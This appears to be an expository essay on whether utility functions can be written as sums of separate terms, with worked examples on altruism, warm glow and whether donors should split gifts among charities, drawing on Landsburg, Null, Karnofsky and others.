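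Two features can be correlated and still be separate considerations. Central flats tend to cost more, for example, but location and cost both belong on the list. The renter needs to know how much each feature contributes while the others stay fixed, which Schwarz calls its subvalue. This can differ from how glad the renter would be to learn that a flat has the feature. A renter may be disappointed to hear that a flat measures 200 square metres, because that suggests a high rent or a remote suburb, even though the space itself has a high subvalue.

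People can make the renter's mistake when they weigh their own good against someone else's. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) describes an example from the economist Theodore Bergstrom in which a couple chooses between two apartments. Suppose the larger one costs an extra £300 a month, split equally, and each partner values the extra space at £100. Each also cares about the other's enjoyment as much as their own, so each counts £200 of benefit against a £150 share of the rent, and they agree to take it. Together they pay £300 for something worth £200 to them, because each has counted the other's enjoyment but not the other's rent. Once they count both, the larger apartment is worth taking only if their separate gains add up to more than the extra cost.

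### When preferences can be written as a sum

Schwarz defines the independence of features in terms of preferences. A renter's preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of two flats that differ in only one feature never depends on the features they share. For example, most renters prefer a rent of £400 to one of £500, whatever the flats' shared size and location. The chapter *Separability* similarly defines an ordering as separable if it is independent of conditions.

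Strong separability extends the requirement to flats that differ in several features at once. Suppose a renter prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 square metres at the beach when both cost £500 a month, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400, perhaps because they would use a cheap flat only at weekends. These choices violate strong separability because the ranking of the two flats depends on the rent, but they don't violate weak separability because the flats differ in both size and location.

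The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, in essence, an additive utility function represents a person's preferences if and only if those preferences are strongly separable. The theorem assumes that the person can rank every pair of options, ranks them transitively and cares about at least three features. If there are uncountably many combinations, it also requires a technical condition.

With only two goods, strong separability is the same as weak separability, so Debreu's result requires a stronger condition called double cancellation. Suppose an agent prefers 5 apples and 2 oranges to 2 apples and 4 oranges, and also prefers 2 apples and 8 oranges to 7 apples and 2 oranges. If its utility is a sum of one term per good, we can add the two comparisons. The utilities of 2 apples and of 2 oranges appear on both sides and cancel, so the agent must prefer 5 apples and 8 oranges to 7 apples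 and 4 oranges. Double cancellation requires this pattern to hold for all quantities. The condition matters here because we are comparing two goods, whether apples and oranges or a person's own good and everyone else's.

Many preferences can be represented by a sum with one term per good, even though the obvious formula for them isn't a sum. In one of Schwarz's exercises, a person cares only about their wealth and height, and their utility is wealth multiplied by height. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ln(wealth) + ln(height) ranks every combination in the same order. People who want to stop a utility function from picking only one good sometimes suggest multiplying the goods together, so that an outcome with none of one good is worth nothing. For choices between outcomes that are certain, this is the same as adding terms with diminishing marginal value.

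The fruit basket in which each pairing of an apple with an orange earned a bonus of a millionth of an orange is another example. Its utility was

U = 1.01a + o + ao/1,000,000

and this formula has no separate terms for the two fruits. But adding the constant 1,010,000 turns it into

(a + 1,000,000)(o + 1,010,000)/1,000,000

and the logarithm of that is a sum, apart from a constant, of an apple term and an orange term. Both have diminishing marginal value. Someone who saw only which baskets the agent chose could not tell whether it liked pairs or tired of each fruit separately.

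Requiring utility to be a sum of one term per feature also fixes the numbers, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. This holds if the features vary finely enough and small changes in them make small differences to utility. Schwarz suggests this as a possible reply to economists who hold that only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

### Factorising without collapse, and collapse without factorising

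A utility function that splits into one term per good can favour a single good or a mix, and so can one that doesn't split. Suppose a fruit grower may enter only one pile in a contest and cares only about the result, so that utility is the larger of 1.01*a* and *o*, where *a* and *o* are the numbers of apples and oranges. The grower should use all million choices on apples. An even split would score 505,000, half the score of a million apples.

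No sum of one term for apples and one for oranges can represent the grower's preferences. With a hundred apples, the grower doesn't care whether there are fifty oranges or none, but with no apples, the grower prefers fifty oranges to none. The orange term would therefore have to be the same for fifty oranges as for none in the first case, and higher for fifty in the second. Relabelling the utilities with a logarithm or any other order-preserving rule cannot remove this contradiction.

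| Utility | Can a sum represent it? | Best use of a million choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01a + o | Yes | All apples |
| 1.01 ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + o) | Yes | Slightly more apples than oranges |
| The larger of 1.01a and o | No | All apples |
| The smaller of a and o | No | Half of each |

The last row is the agent that wants one apple and one orange for each fruit salad.

So the objection to splitting a utility function into one term per good is a fair warning. But Yudkowsky's agent takes a million apples because each of its terms is linear, and an agent whose utility function didn't split this way could still choose only one good.

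### A coin flip that tests for a sum

When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them isn't enough to determine what an agent will choose. An expected utility maximiser ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities, so replacing the utility function with its logarithm can change the agent's choices.

Offering such an agent a choice between two coin flips tests whether its utility is additive. In the first, heads gives the best level of both goods and tails gives the worst level of both. In the second, heads gives the best level of one good and the worst of the other, and tails gives the reverse. Each flip gives an even chance of the best or worst level of each good, so an agent that adds up the goods' separate values must be indifferent between the flips. If the agent prefers one flip, dislike of risk in either good alone cannot explain why, because that risk is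 the same in both.

Suppose two agents are choosing between baskets that hold either one or four of each fruit. One has utility *a* × *o* and the other has ln *a* + ln *o*, so they rank all certain baskets identically. They are then offered two coin flips. The first gives either four of both fruits or one of both, and the second gives four of one fruit and one of the other, with the coin deciding which. For the agent that multiplies, the first flip has an expected utility of (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5 and the second has 4, so it strongly prefers the first. For the agent that adds logarithms, both have an expected utility of about 1.39, so it is indifferent.

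*Factored Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, describes the two ways in which goods can fail the test. Goods are complements if having one makes the other more valuable. A plane ticket and a hotel room for the same day are complements, because a traveller has little use for either without the other. Written as an inequality, this is

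u(plane and hotel) − u(hotel only) > u(plane only) − u(neither)

Moving the terms around gives

u(plane and hotel) + u(neither) > u(plane only) + u(hotel only)

and halving both sides turns it into the preference between coin flips. Goods are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, as with two outings on the same day for someone with the energy for only one. The classification can depend on circumstances. If both outings are near each other but a long way from the hotel, they may be complements, since together they justify a journey that neither would justify alone.

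The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa used a multiplicative form that allows for both cases. It applies when an agent's preferences among gambles on each good don't depend on the fixed level of the other. With two goods, it is

U = k<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + k k<sub>1</sub>k<sub>2</sub>u<sub>1</sub>u<sub>2</sub>

Here u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> are the separate utilities of the two goods, each running from 0 when the good is at its worst to 1 when it is at its best. The scaling constant k<sub>1</sub> is the total utility when the first good is at its best and the second at its worst, and k<sub>2</sub> is the total utility in the opposite case. The constant *k* is set so that the total utility is 1 when both goods are at their best.

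If both scaling constants are 0.4, then with both goods at their best, 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.16*k* = 1, so *k* = 1.25. An outcome with one good at its best and the other at its worst is worth 0.4, and so is a coin flip between the two such outcomes. A second flip, between both goods at their best and both at their worst, is worth 0.5. The agent prefers the second flip, so its utility isn't additive. If both constants are 0.6 instead, *k* is about −0.56 and the first flip is worth 0.6. The agent then prefers the first flip, which guarantees that exactly one good is at its best.

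Suppose one good is your own career and the other is your sister's. If you would enjoy success far less while she was struggling, you might prefer a coin flip in which you both succeed or both fail. If the two of you share your money and one good salary is enough, you might prefer to be sure that exactly one of you succeeds. In either case you care about both careers, but a sum of a selfish term and an unselfish term can't represent your preference between the gambles.

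The same two cases differ in how the agent divides a budget. Suppose the budget is just enough to raise either good from worst to best, and each good's separate utility rises in proportion to spending. If the share spent on the first good is *x*, then with scaling constants of 0.4 the total is

U = 0.4 + 0.2x(1 − x)

which is highest at an even split, where it equals 0.45. With constants of 0.6 the total is 0.6 − 0.2x(1 − x), which is highest when everything goes to one good. The separate utilities are straight lines in both cases. Whether the agent mixes depends on how the goods interact, even though it makes these spending choices without any risk.

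### A dinner for two, and a neighbour's salary

A person's good can also depend on another's because they take pleasure in it. Simon and colleagues model this by letting each person's value function contain the other person's value. One of their examples is a couple choosing a restaurant, where one partner likes spicy food and the other prefers it mild. Let v<sub>1</sub> be the spice lover's enjoyment of the food alone and v<sub>2</sub> the other partner's. Their overall values are

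V<sub>1</sub> = 0.2v<sub>1</sub> + 0.8V<sub>2</sub>

V<sub>2</sub> = 0.5v<sub>2</sub> + 0.5V<sub>1</sub>

This looks circular, since each is happier when the other is happier. But two equations with two unknowns usually have a solution. Substituting the second into the first gives V<sub>1</sub> = 0.2v<sub>1</sub> + 0.4v<sub>2</sub> + 0.4V<sub>1</sub>, and collecting the terms gives

V<sub>1</sub> = ⅓v<sub>1</sub> + ⅔v<sub>2</sub>

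In the same way, V<sub>2</sub> = ⅙v<sub>1</sub> + ⅚v<sub>2</sub>. The spice lover directly puts a weight of only 0.2 on their own food, but the total weight is a third because the partner cares about their enjoyment too.

Each diner still cares fully about the other's enjoyment, but each one's overall value is a sum with one term per meal, so the rules for sums still apply. Let *x* be the spiciness of the food, from 0 to 1. Simon and colleagues set the spice lover's enjoyment, v<sub>1</sub>, to √x, so that the first bit of spice matters most, and the partner's, v<sub>2</sub>, to 1 − x. The spice lover's overall value is then highest at a spiciness of about 0.06, and the partner's at 0.01. If the spice lover's enjoyment instead rose in proportion to the spice, every increase would lower both overall values, and their choices would collapse to food with no spice, even though each takes pleasure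 in the other's meal.

The outcome changes when one person's enjoyment multiplies the other's. In a variation, Simon and colleagues keep the spice lover's equation but make the partner's overall value V<sub>2</sub> = v<sub>2</sub>V<sub>1</sub>, so the partner can't enjoy even a perfect meal while the spice lover is miserable. With the original tastes, the levels of spice worth considering move up to between about 0.13 and 0.25; outside that range, some change would suit both diners better. If the spice lover's enjoyment instead rises in proportion to the spice, each diner's enjoyment of their own food is linear, but the partner still chooses a compromise, at about 0.31.

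In models like these, two people can care about each other only up to a limit. If each added twice the other's overall value to their own enjoyment, the solution would be V<sub>1</sub> = −(v<sub>1</sub> + 2v<sub>2</sub>)/3, and better food would make both of them worse off. Simon and colleagues avoid this in the additive case by using nonnegative weights that sum to one.

They also define altruistic preferences so that a Pareto improvement, which benefits at least one person and harms nobody, is always preferable. This definition excludes many ordinary feelings about other people. Schwarz gives an exercise about someone who wants their own pleasure and that of three friends to be equal. If the other three people are at 2, this person would rather the third friend were at 2 than at 8, but if the others are at 8, they would rather the third friend were at 8 too. Their preference about one friend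 depends on how the rest are doing, so even weak separability fails. Simon and colleagues point out that Debreu's independence condition rules out an explicit concern with equality or social comparison.

In its simplest form, concern about relative income can be written as a sum of separate terms, such as a person's own income minus half their neighbour's. Utility no longer splits this way when the effect of the neighbour's income depends on who earns more. Suppose a person counts each pound of their own income as 1 and each pound of their neighbour's as 1.2, but subtracts 1.5 for every pound by which the neighbour earns more. If the person earns £50,000, a rise in the neighbour's salary from £40,000 to £50,000 increases the person's utility by 12,000. If the person earns £30,000, the same rise adds 12,000 but subtracts 15,000, so their utility falls by 3,000.

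If this person and the neighbour have equal incomes and the person divides a gift of £100 between them, each pound passed to the neighbour raises the person's utility by 0.2 until the two have £50 each. Beyond that point, each pound widens the gap by £2 and lowers utility by 2.8 overall. The person therefore does best by splitting the gift evenly, although the effect of each pound is constant on each side of the halfway mark. Diminishing marginal value can produce the same even split, so experiments on giving have to vary both the price of giving and who starts with more to tell the two explanations apart.

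### Twenty numbers or a thousand

Separate terms make preferences much easier to find out and to compute with. In another of Schwarz's exercises, an agent cares about ten independent yes-or-no questions. The answers can combine in 1,024 ways, and a general utility function may need a number for each combination. An additive function needs at most twenty numbers, one for each answer to each question.

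*Factored Utility* explains how to obtain the numbers for an additive function. For each feature, the interviewer assigns 0 to its value in the worst outcome and 1 to its value in the best, finds the person's values for the levels in between, and gives the feature a weight. The weights sum to one. To find the weight a person puts on their spouse, Simon and colleagues suggest asking whether they would give up two of their four hours of leisure this weekend if it would raise their spouse's overall value from its lowest level to its highest. Suppose the person is indifferent, and their value for leisure rises in proportion to the hours, from 0 for none to 1 for four. Half the weight on their own leisure then equals the whole weight on the spouse, so the weights are two thirds for leisure and one third for the spouse.

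Those weights depend on the best and worst outcomes that the interviewer chose, so they don't measure how selfish the person is. If the worst weekend for the spouse included a night in hospital, the spouse's weight would rise without any change in how much the person cared. The method also assumes that the answer would be the same whatever the levels of the other features. An interviewer can check this by changing one of those features and asking again, though few people will want to repeat the exercise for every combination.

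A utility function can also add up terms for small groups of features, which puts it between a sum of single-feature terms and a full list of combinations. The renter with the beach flat could have one term for each combination of size, location and rent, and another for the length of the lease. *Factored Utility* calls this generalised additive independence and says it makes the interview much harder, because the same feature can appear in several terms. It still needs far fewer numbers than a full list. With ten yes-or-no questions, a term for every pair takes at most 180 numbers, while the full list takes 1,024. Terms for pairs can capture how the plane and the hotel interact, or a person's career and their sister's, but they can miss a concern that depends on everyone at once, such as whether four friends are equally happy.

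Schwarz gives a deeper reason for using separate terms. If someone wants happiness for its own sake, a happier life should be better for them whenever everything else they care about stays the same. If their preferences over a list of features aren't separable, that suggests the features aren't what they fundamentally want. The traveller, for example, wants a plane ticket and a hotel room only as means to a holiday, and their preferences may well be separable over a list that includes the holiday instead.

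This defence works for the traveller but is less convincing for the person who wants four friends to be equally happy. We could add equality to the list as a fifth item, but the four levels of pleasure already determine whether they are equal. Nobody can therefore compare two outcomes that differ only in equality, as the test for separability requires. The defence also risks becoming true by definition. Any consistent preferences become separable if the list has a single entry for how good the outcome is overall, but we can't learn from that entry how the person weighs their own good against other people's.

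The Watcher would be right that such a person's utility function has no selfish and unselfish components. It doesn't follow that the person has selfish and unselfish parts in some less orderly sense. Their preferences about the four friends can be complete and transitive, and a single utility function can represent them without a term for the person's own happiness that stays the same whatever happens to the friends.

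## A donor choosing among charities

Someone who has eaten nine apples has a good reason to want an orange next, but hunger is just as urgent after a person gives $100 to fight it. The economist Steven Landsburg (1997) concluded in *Giving your all*, a column for the online magazine *Slate*, that a small donor who cares only about the recipients should give everything to one charity.

Suppose you give $100 to the aid agency CARE today because you think it will do more good there than at the American Cancer Society. Tomorrow you have another $100 to give. Your first gift has not noticeably reduced the number of hungry children, so if CARE was the better choice today, it still is tomorrow. Landsburg contrasts this with leisure, where two hours of golf reduce your need for exercise and leave you freer to see a film.

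He also asks what you would do if a stranger told you they were giving $100 to CARE. You probably wouldn't decide that CARE had received enough and send your own money to the Cancer Society. The stranger's $100 does just as much for CARE as yours would, so if their gift is no reason to switch charities, neither is your own earlier gift. Econlib (2008) likewise argues that your gifts won't turn the world's most important cause into the second most important unless you are both extremely rich and extremely generous.

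Landsburg's argument doesn't require the value of charity to be linear. Let U(x, y) be the value of what two charities achieve with budgets of *x* and *y*. If a donor adds *a* to the first budget and *b* to the second, then for small gifts

U(x + a, y + b) ≈ U(x, y) + pa + qb

where *p* is the value of one more dollar to the first charity at its present budget and *q* is the value of one more dollar to the second. The donor can't affect U(x, y), *p* or *q*, so what remains is the linear agent's problem from the first section. All the money should go to the charity with the larger of *p* and *q*. *The one charity theorem*, an informal mathematical note, gives the same proof for any number of charities. It works because even a curve looks straight if you see only a short enough piece of it.

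The agent with logarithmic utility chose a nearly even mix of fruit because it started with an empty basket, where one apple sharply reduced the value of the next. A donor to two large charities has the same kind of utility function, but is like an agent that starts with ten million apples and ten million oranges, for whom one more apple barely reduces the value of the next.

### The gift at which splitting pays

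Landsburg says the approximation is good when the gift is small relative to the charities' existing funds. *On Charities and Linear Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this comparison is not enough by itself, because effectiveness might fall sharply after the first $50 even at a charity with a large endowment. Under a better test, proposed in one of the comments, a donor should give to a single charity as long as the gift lowers that charity's effectiveness by less than the gap between it and the second best.

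Suppose charities A and B each have a budget of $10 million, and the next dollar does 1.01 units of good at A and 1 unit at B. Let the value of a further dollar fall in inverse proportion to the charity's budget. After a gift of *g* dollars to A, the next dollar there is worth

1.01 × 10,000,000/(10,000,000 + g)

A gift of $100 lowers this from 1.01 to 1.00999, which is still more than B's 1. The two are equal when *g* reaches $100,000. The donor should therefore give the first $100,000 to A and split the rest almost equally between the two charities, so the best use of $1 million is about $552,000 for A and $448,000 for B.

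With returns of this kind, if the next dollar given to A does *w* times as much good as the next dollar given to B, splitting the gift does more good than giving it all to A only when the gift exceeds (*w* − 1) times A's existing budget.

| Value of A's next dollar (B = 1) | A has $10,000 | A has $1 million | A has $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | $100 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1.10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
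| 2 | $10,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $90,000 | $9 million | $90 million |

Someone with $100 for two village clubs may therefore be right to split it, but only if the clubs differ in value by no more than about 1%. Few donors can judge charities that finely, and choosing the worse one matters little when they are so close. As with the fruit, an even split loses much value only when the gap is wider.

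The proof also assumes that value changes smoothly. If two charities each need exactly $50 more to buy a machine, a donor with $100 should give $50 to each. *The one charity theorem* accepts this exception but notes that the donor must be able to predict where the threshold lies. Suppose a crowdfunding project will go ahead only if it raises $10,000, and the donor has no idea how much other people will give. A gift of $100 then has roughly a 1% chance of getting the project to its target, and $50 has roughly half that chance, so the expected value is close to linear in the size of the gift.

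Charities may also make each other more effective. A clinic does more good if another charity has built a road to it. The bonus for pairs of fruit led to a mix for the same reason, but there the agent supplied both fruits in each pair. Here, other donors have already paid for most of the road, and the value of the next dollar to the clinic includes the road's effect. A donor with $100 can add very little to that effect by also paying for a few metres of road.

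### Not knowing which charity is better

A donor who wants to do as much expected good as possible shouldn't split a donation just because they don't know which charity is best, though donors often defend splitting this way. Suppose there is a 60% chance that $100 does 200 units of good at charity A and 100 at charity B, and a 40% chance that it is the other way round. Giving everything to A does 160 units of good in expectation, giving everything to B does 140, and an even split does 150, so this donor should choose A. Giving $60 to A and $40 to B to match the odds does 152 units in expectation, and is the same mistake that Rubinstein's card guessers make.

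Investors diversify because they dislike risk, and a donor might diversify for the same reason. Suppose charities A and B each have a 50% chance of achieving anything, independently. If they succeed, $100 buys 120 units of good at A or 100 at B. A donor who scores their own achievement as the square root of the units gets an expected score of 5.5 from giving everything to A and 6.3 from an even split. They prefer the split, although it lowers the expected good from 60 units to 55.

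This donor dislikes the risk that their own gift will achieve nothing, but the people who need help have no reason to care which donor's gift succeeded. If the donor instead applies the square root to the total that all donors achieve, say a million units plus whatever their own $100 adds, the curve is almost straight over such a small range, so A is again the better choice. Such a donor might have reason to favour a charity that tends to succeed when others fail. That could change which charity ranks first, but the whole $100 should still go to it.

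Learning is a better reason to give to more than one charity. A small charity may need a little money to test a new method, and that test can be worth more than anything the donor's favourite charity would do with the same sum. In the discussion of *On Charities and Linear Utility*, one commenter replied that such a charity has very high returns that fall quickly, so it should get the money first, until its returns drop below those of the next best charity. For someone giving $100, that will usually mean giving the whole sum to the test. *The one charity theorem* suggests that donors can also benefit from learning by saving small donations and giving a larger sum later, when they know more.

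Small donors also face a coordination problem, because together they can give as much as a large donor. Suppose 10,000 people with $100 each all think A is better by 1%. If they all give to A at once, it receives $1 million and its last dollar is worth only 0.92, less than a dollar given to B. Together they do about 2% less good than if they had given $552,000 to A and the rest to B. Each person could split their gift to avoid this, but the group would do just as well if each person gave everything to one charity, choosing A with a probability of 55%.

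If the donors give one after another and can see the totals, they don't need to plan. The first thousand give to A, and later donors give to whichever charity would do the most good with their donation at the time. Donors also disagree about which causes matter, so even if everyone took Landsburg's advice, they would not all choose the same charity.

Landsburg assumes in his proof that the donor's total giving is fixed. Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, replied that nobody he knew gave that way. If a second appeal persuades someone to give $60 to each of two charities instead of $100 to one, the recipients may well gain. But a donor who has $120 to spare and cares only about results would do more good by giving all of it to the better charity.

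### Warm glow

Landsburg concluded that people who split their gifts are partly giving for their own satisfaction. A donor who cares only about recipients should give to one charity, but someone who enjoys supporting good causes may get more pleasure from giving to ten. In his mathematics, the first donor cares about how much money each charity ends up with, and the second cares about how much they gave to each. The second donor's own giving starts at zero, so the linear approximation fails.

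James Andreoni's 1990 article *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* gave economists their standard model of this satisfaction, which they call warm glow. Pure altruists and pure warm-glow givers both get utility from their own consumption, but the altruists also get it from the total supply of some public good, such as relief from poverty, while the warm-glow givers get it from the size of their own gift. Most people are presumably somewhere in between.

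The two motives lead to different behaviour when someone else gives. If the government taxes the altruist a dollar and spends it on poverty relief, the altruist can give a dollar less and be exactly as well off as before. A person who wants the warm glow won't cut back as much, because the government's dollar gives them no glow. Clair Null's *Warm glow, information, and inefficient charitable giving* (2011) studies how warm glow affects the choice between charities. A working-paper version cites an experiment by Crumpler and Grossman in which the experimenters cut their own contribution to the charity by a dollar for every dollar that subjects gave. Over half the subjects still gave, though their gifts gained the charity nothing.

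Warm glow alone doesn't explain splitting. As Null points out, donors in Andreoni's model get their satisfaction from the total they give, and $100 to one charity produces the same total as $50 to each of two. Null therefore assumes a separate glow from each charity, which grows more slowly as the gift to that charity increases. Suppose charity A does 1.5 units of good per dollar and B does 1, and the donor's utility is

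U = 1.5a + b + 4√a + 4√b

where *a* and *b* are the dollars given to each, and the square roots are the glow. With $100 to give, the best division is about $92 to A and $8 to B. The donor does four units less good than if everything had gone to A, but gains nearly ten units of glow.

Even a vain donor may give to only one charity. Econlib describes donors who care only about their self-image, which depends on how much good they expect their gifts to do. They would find out which charity was best and give to it, as an altruist would. Donors split their gifts when they are proud of the number of causes they support or feel that each cause has a claim on them.

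Yudkowsky (2009), in *Purchase fuzzies and utilons separately*, advises people who want both the warm feelings that come from helping ("fuzzies") and units of actual good ("utilons") to seek them separately. He starts with an old puzzle in economics about a lawyer who spends an hour working in a soup kitchen, although an extra hour at the office would earn enough to pay someone else to do the work. Yudkowsky has no objection if the hour keeps the lawyer motivated, but says the lawyer should also donate the pay from some hours at the office. For his own warm feelings, he finds that a trivial good deed, such as holding a door open for an old lady, is enough.

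In the example above, a free good deed that gave the same glow as the $8 would let the donor send all $100 to A. The donor still gets both warm feelings and results, but gets each from the cheapest source. This resembles what the Watcher describes, but it comes from an additive utility function with one linear term and one that flattens out.

The advice depends on people being able to separate doing good from feeling good about giving. One commenter on *On Charities and Linear Utility* suspected that most people give for their image, and that if they could get the same feeling for less money, they would give no more and do less good overall.

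### Three charities with different matching rates

Null's experiment tested whether donors give everything to the charity where their money goes furthest. The subjects were 205 members of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs near San Francisco, all of which raise money for good causes. Each divided $100 of grant money between their own club and three development charities with similar missions: CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam. They then divided the development charities' share among the three under several sets of matching rates. At the end of each session, the experimenter picked one subject at random and paid out one of that person's decisions in real money.

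When every dollar was matched with $1, 70% of the subjects gave something to all three charities and 17% gave to only one. Someone who cared only about results could reasonably do either if they thought the charities equally good. But if the matching rates differed at all, that donor should have given everything to the charity with the highest rate.

Null then added $1.50, $1 or 50 cents to each dollar given, with the rates randomly assigned to the charities, so a dollar was worth $2.50 at the charity with the highest rate and $1.50 at the one with the lowest. Another decision used rates of $1.25, $1 and 50 cents. Only 14 of the 205 subjects gave everything to the charity with the highest rate among those they had chosen. Another 62 moved part of their gift towards charities with higher rates, 44 changed nothing, and 23 moved money towards charities with lower rates. Excluding the 44 who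 changed nothing, the subjects gave up matching funds worth about a quarter of what they gave.

This is much stronger evidence against a linear utility function than mixed choices between goods that differ by 1%. In the first of these decisions, a donor who splits $100 evenly gets $200 to the charities, while one who gives it all to the charity with the highest match rate gets $250 to that charity.

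To separate warm glow from dislike of risk, Null added a 20% chance that each charity's match would fail, and in some decisions let subjects accept a lower but guaranteed rate. Null classified subjects as risk averse if they spread their money more evenly when the risk appeared or accepted the lower guaranteed rate. Among the subjects who had responded to the matching rates without switching completely, Null could classify 89. Of these, 29 were risk averse, and Null attributed the other 60 subjects' splits to warm glow.

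That label could cover several motives, because the experiment didn't measure anyone's feelings. A person who thought it unfair to leave out a charity, or who habitually divided things equally, would have behaved the same way. Some subjects may also have misunderstood the task. In one decision, they could pay $5 from their gift to find out which charity would get a match of $3 per dollar given while the others got $1.50. With $100 to give, the information would have raised the expected total for the charities from $300 to $380. Among the 140 subjects for whom it was worthwhile, 41% bought it. But when Null gave a subset of the subjects the same choice for their own profit, 40% of those who would have gained from the information still didn't buy it.

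A second group of 191 subjects, mostly students who were used to experiments and could keep the money, made similar choices. They gave up about 30% of the value of their gifts, which makes it unlikely that confusion among the club members was the main explanation.

Matching rates may also be a poor stand-in for effectiveness. Hungerman and Wilhelm, in *Impure Impact Giving*, argue that donors see their own gift and the matching money it attracts as different things, and their data on real donations fit this view better than they fit earlier models. A donor who ignores a match because it is someone else's money might respond more strongly to learning that one charity saves twice as many lives per dollar.

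### Ten people who each need $100

In *The Preference for Distributed Helping*, Sharps and Schroeder (2019) tested whether people spread their help because it feels fair. Across nine experiments with 3,016 participants, people generally preferred to help several people a little rather than one person a lot. In the first experiment, 99 participants imagined ten people who each needed $100 and chose how to divide $100 among them; 48% gave each person $10, and 22% gave one person the full $100.

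In the second experiment, 186 participants saw five real profiles of farmers who each wanted $100 for seeds. Given an imaginary $100, 74% divided it equally and 13% gave it all to one farmer. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, they rated an equal division 6.3 on average and a gift to one farmer 3.1. Those who saw a larger difference in fairness were also more likely to spread the money more widely. The participants rated fairness before they chose, which may have made them think more about it.

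A third experiment gave participants an imaginary $400 to divide among four women who each wanted $600 for a business. When each woman had already raised $100, 86% of participants gave something to all four and only 7% gave to just one. When one woman had raised $100 and the others $400, 58% still gave to all four and 19% gave to one. Participants shifted money towards the woman in greater need, but only 4% divided it so that all four ended up with the same amount. Sharps and Schroeder infer that people care more about treating everyone equally when they give than about equal results.

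These three experiments don't test Landsburg's argument directly, because $100 is a large sum to a recipient who needs $100. The first $10 may buy a farmer's best seeds, or it may be too little to be useful. In either case, the gift's value would be far from linear in the amount given. Null's donors provide a better test, since nobody could think that a few more dollars would use up Oxfam's opportunities to help.

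Sharps and Schroeder also used real money, and found that people gave more in total when they saw more people in need if they chose an amount for each person separately, but not if they made a single decision for the whole group. This supports part of Salmon's objection, since a donor's total can depend on how many requests they consider. Splitting may also have social rewards. *Distributing Help Enhances Moral Judgment* (2026) examines how people judge donors by how widely they spread their gifts, while Behavioral Scientist's *Spreading the Wealth* describes a wish to be fair even when nobody is watching.

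Splitting a donation can do good even if it isn't the best use of the money. Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene (2023) studied donations split between a donor's favourite charity and a highly effective one. Suppose the favourite does 1 unit of good per dollar and the effective charity does 10. Giving $100 to the favourite does 100 units of good, splitting it evenly does 550, and giving it all to the effective charity does 1,000. A donor who would accept the even split but would never give up their favourite does more than five times as much good by splitting as by giving only to the favourite.

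### A funder with a hundred million dollars

Landsburg's argument does not apply to a donor large enough to use up the best opportunities. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, advised the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on giving away their fortune. It said that its recommendations had led to over $100 million of grants in 2016 (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) why the organisation didn't concentrate on a single cause. A worldview, in his sense, is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour health programmes for the world's poorest people, another the welfare of farm animals, and another the prevention of global catastrophes. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources, though not necessarily equal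 amounts, behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

Karnofsky estimates that tens of millions of dollars a year would fund the best opportunities in causes such as farm animal welfare, and that beyond that point ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the first $10 million spent on the best one does 5 units of good, while the first $10 million spent on any other does 1 unit. Spending $100 million on the best does 10 units, while spending $10 million on each does 5 + 9 = 14. Splitting the money equally does more good than spending it all on the best worldview as long as the best is less than nine times as good as each of the others.

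An uneven split does better than either. If the rule about ten times the money holds at every scale, the ideal plan gives about 53% of the budget to the best worldview and 5% to each of the others, for a total of nearly 16 units. If the best worldview were 100 times as good as the others, its share would rise to about 99%.

The case against diversification is that the differences may be at least that large. Karnofsky compares a charity that prevents the loss of a year of human life for about $100 with campaigns that free hens from cages. He estimates that the campaigns spare over 200 hens per dollar and supposes that each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, or about one cent per hen-year. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, and no good if hens don't matter morally. It would be a coincidence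 if the true value of a hen's life made the two equally good per dollar.

Uncertainty alone doesn't remove the problem. If there is a 10% chance that a hen-year is worth a tenth of a human year, and otherwise it is worth nothing, the campaigns are still 100 times as good in expectation. Karnofsky accepts that Open Philanthropy should be neutral about risk, since a funder that does no good doesn't suffer as a bankrupt investor does. But he distrusts calculations that multiply such poorly grounded numbers. He tends to think that the plausible worldviews are roughly comparable, though he finds this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally. The expected-value argument for diversification depends heavily on that judgement. He says that if one worldview offers opportunities orders of magnitude better, this probably outweighs diminishing returns.

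Some of his other reasons don't require the funder to compare worldviews on one scale. He imagines people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money should fund each person's favourite causes until returns fall steeply. By his figures, a rich person who spent only a tenth of the money on their own cause would still achieve half as much for it as if they had spent it all there, and the others would gain a great deal.

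A funder also has practical reasons to work in several causes. If it has staff and expertise in each, it can expand quickly when it changes its mind about which is best, and it can advise donors with a wider range of views. Working in several causes also lets it apply lessons from one to another, makes its motives easier for outsiders to understand, and helps with morale and recruitment. It helps the funder judge its own record too, because a funder that puts everything into one long shot may never have a success, and then it won't know whether it chose badly or was unlucky.

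These arguments leave open how much money each worldview should get. An even division depends on how the funder counts worldviews, since treating two kinds of animal welfare as separate would give animal welfare a larger share. Grouping has a similar effect when people spread their choices across whatever categories they are shown. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews, sized partly by how plausible the funder finds each one, how much value is at stake and what fair agreements between them would require. Weighting by plausibility avoids some of the double counting, because splitting a worldview in two also divides its probability. But weighting by the value at stake requires comparisons between worldviews, and Karnofsky had written in 2016 that there might be no meaningful way to make some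 of them.

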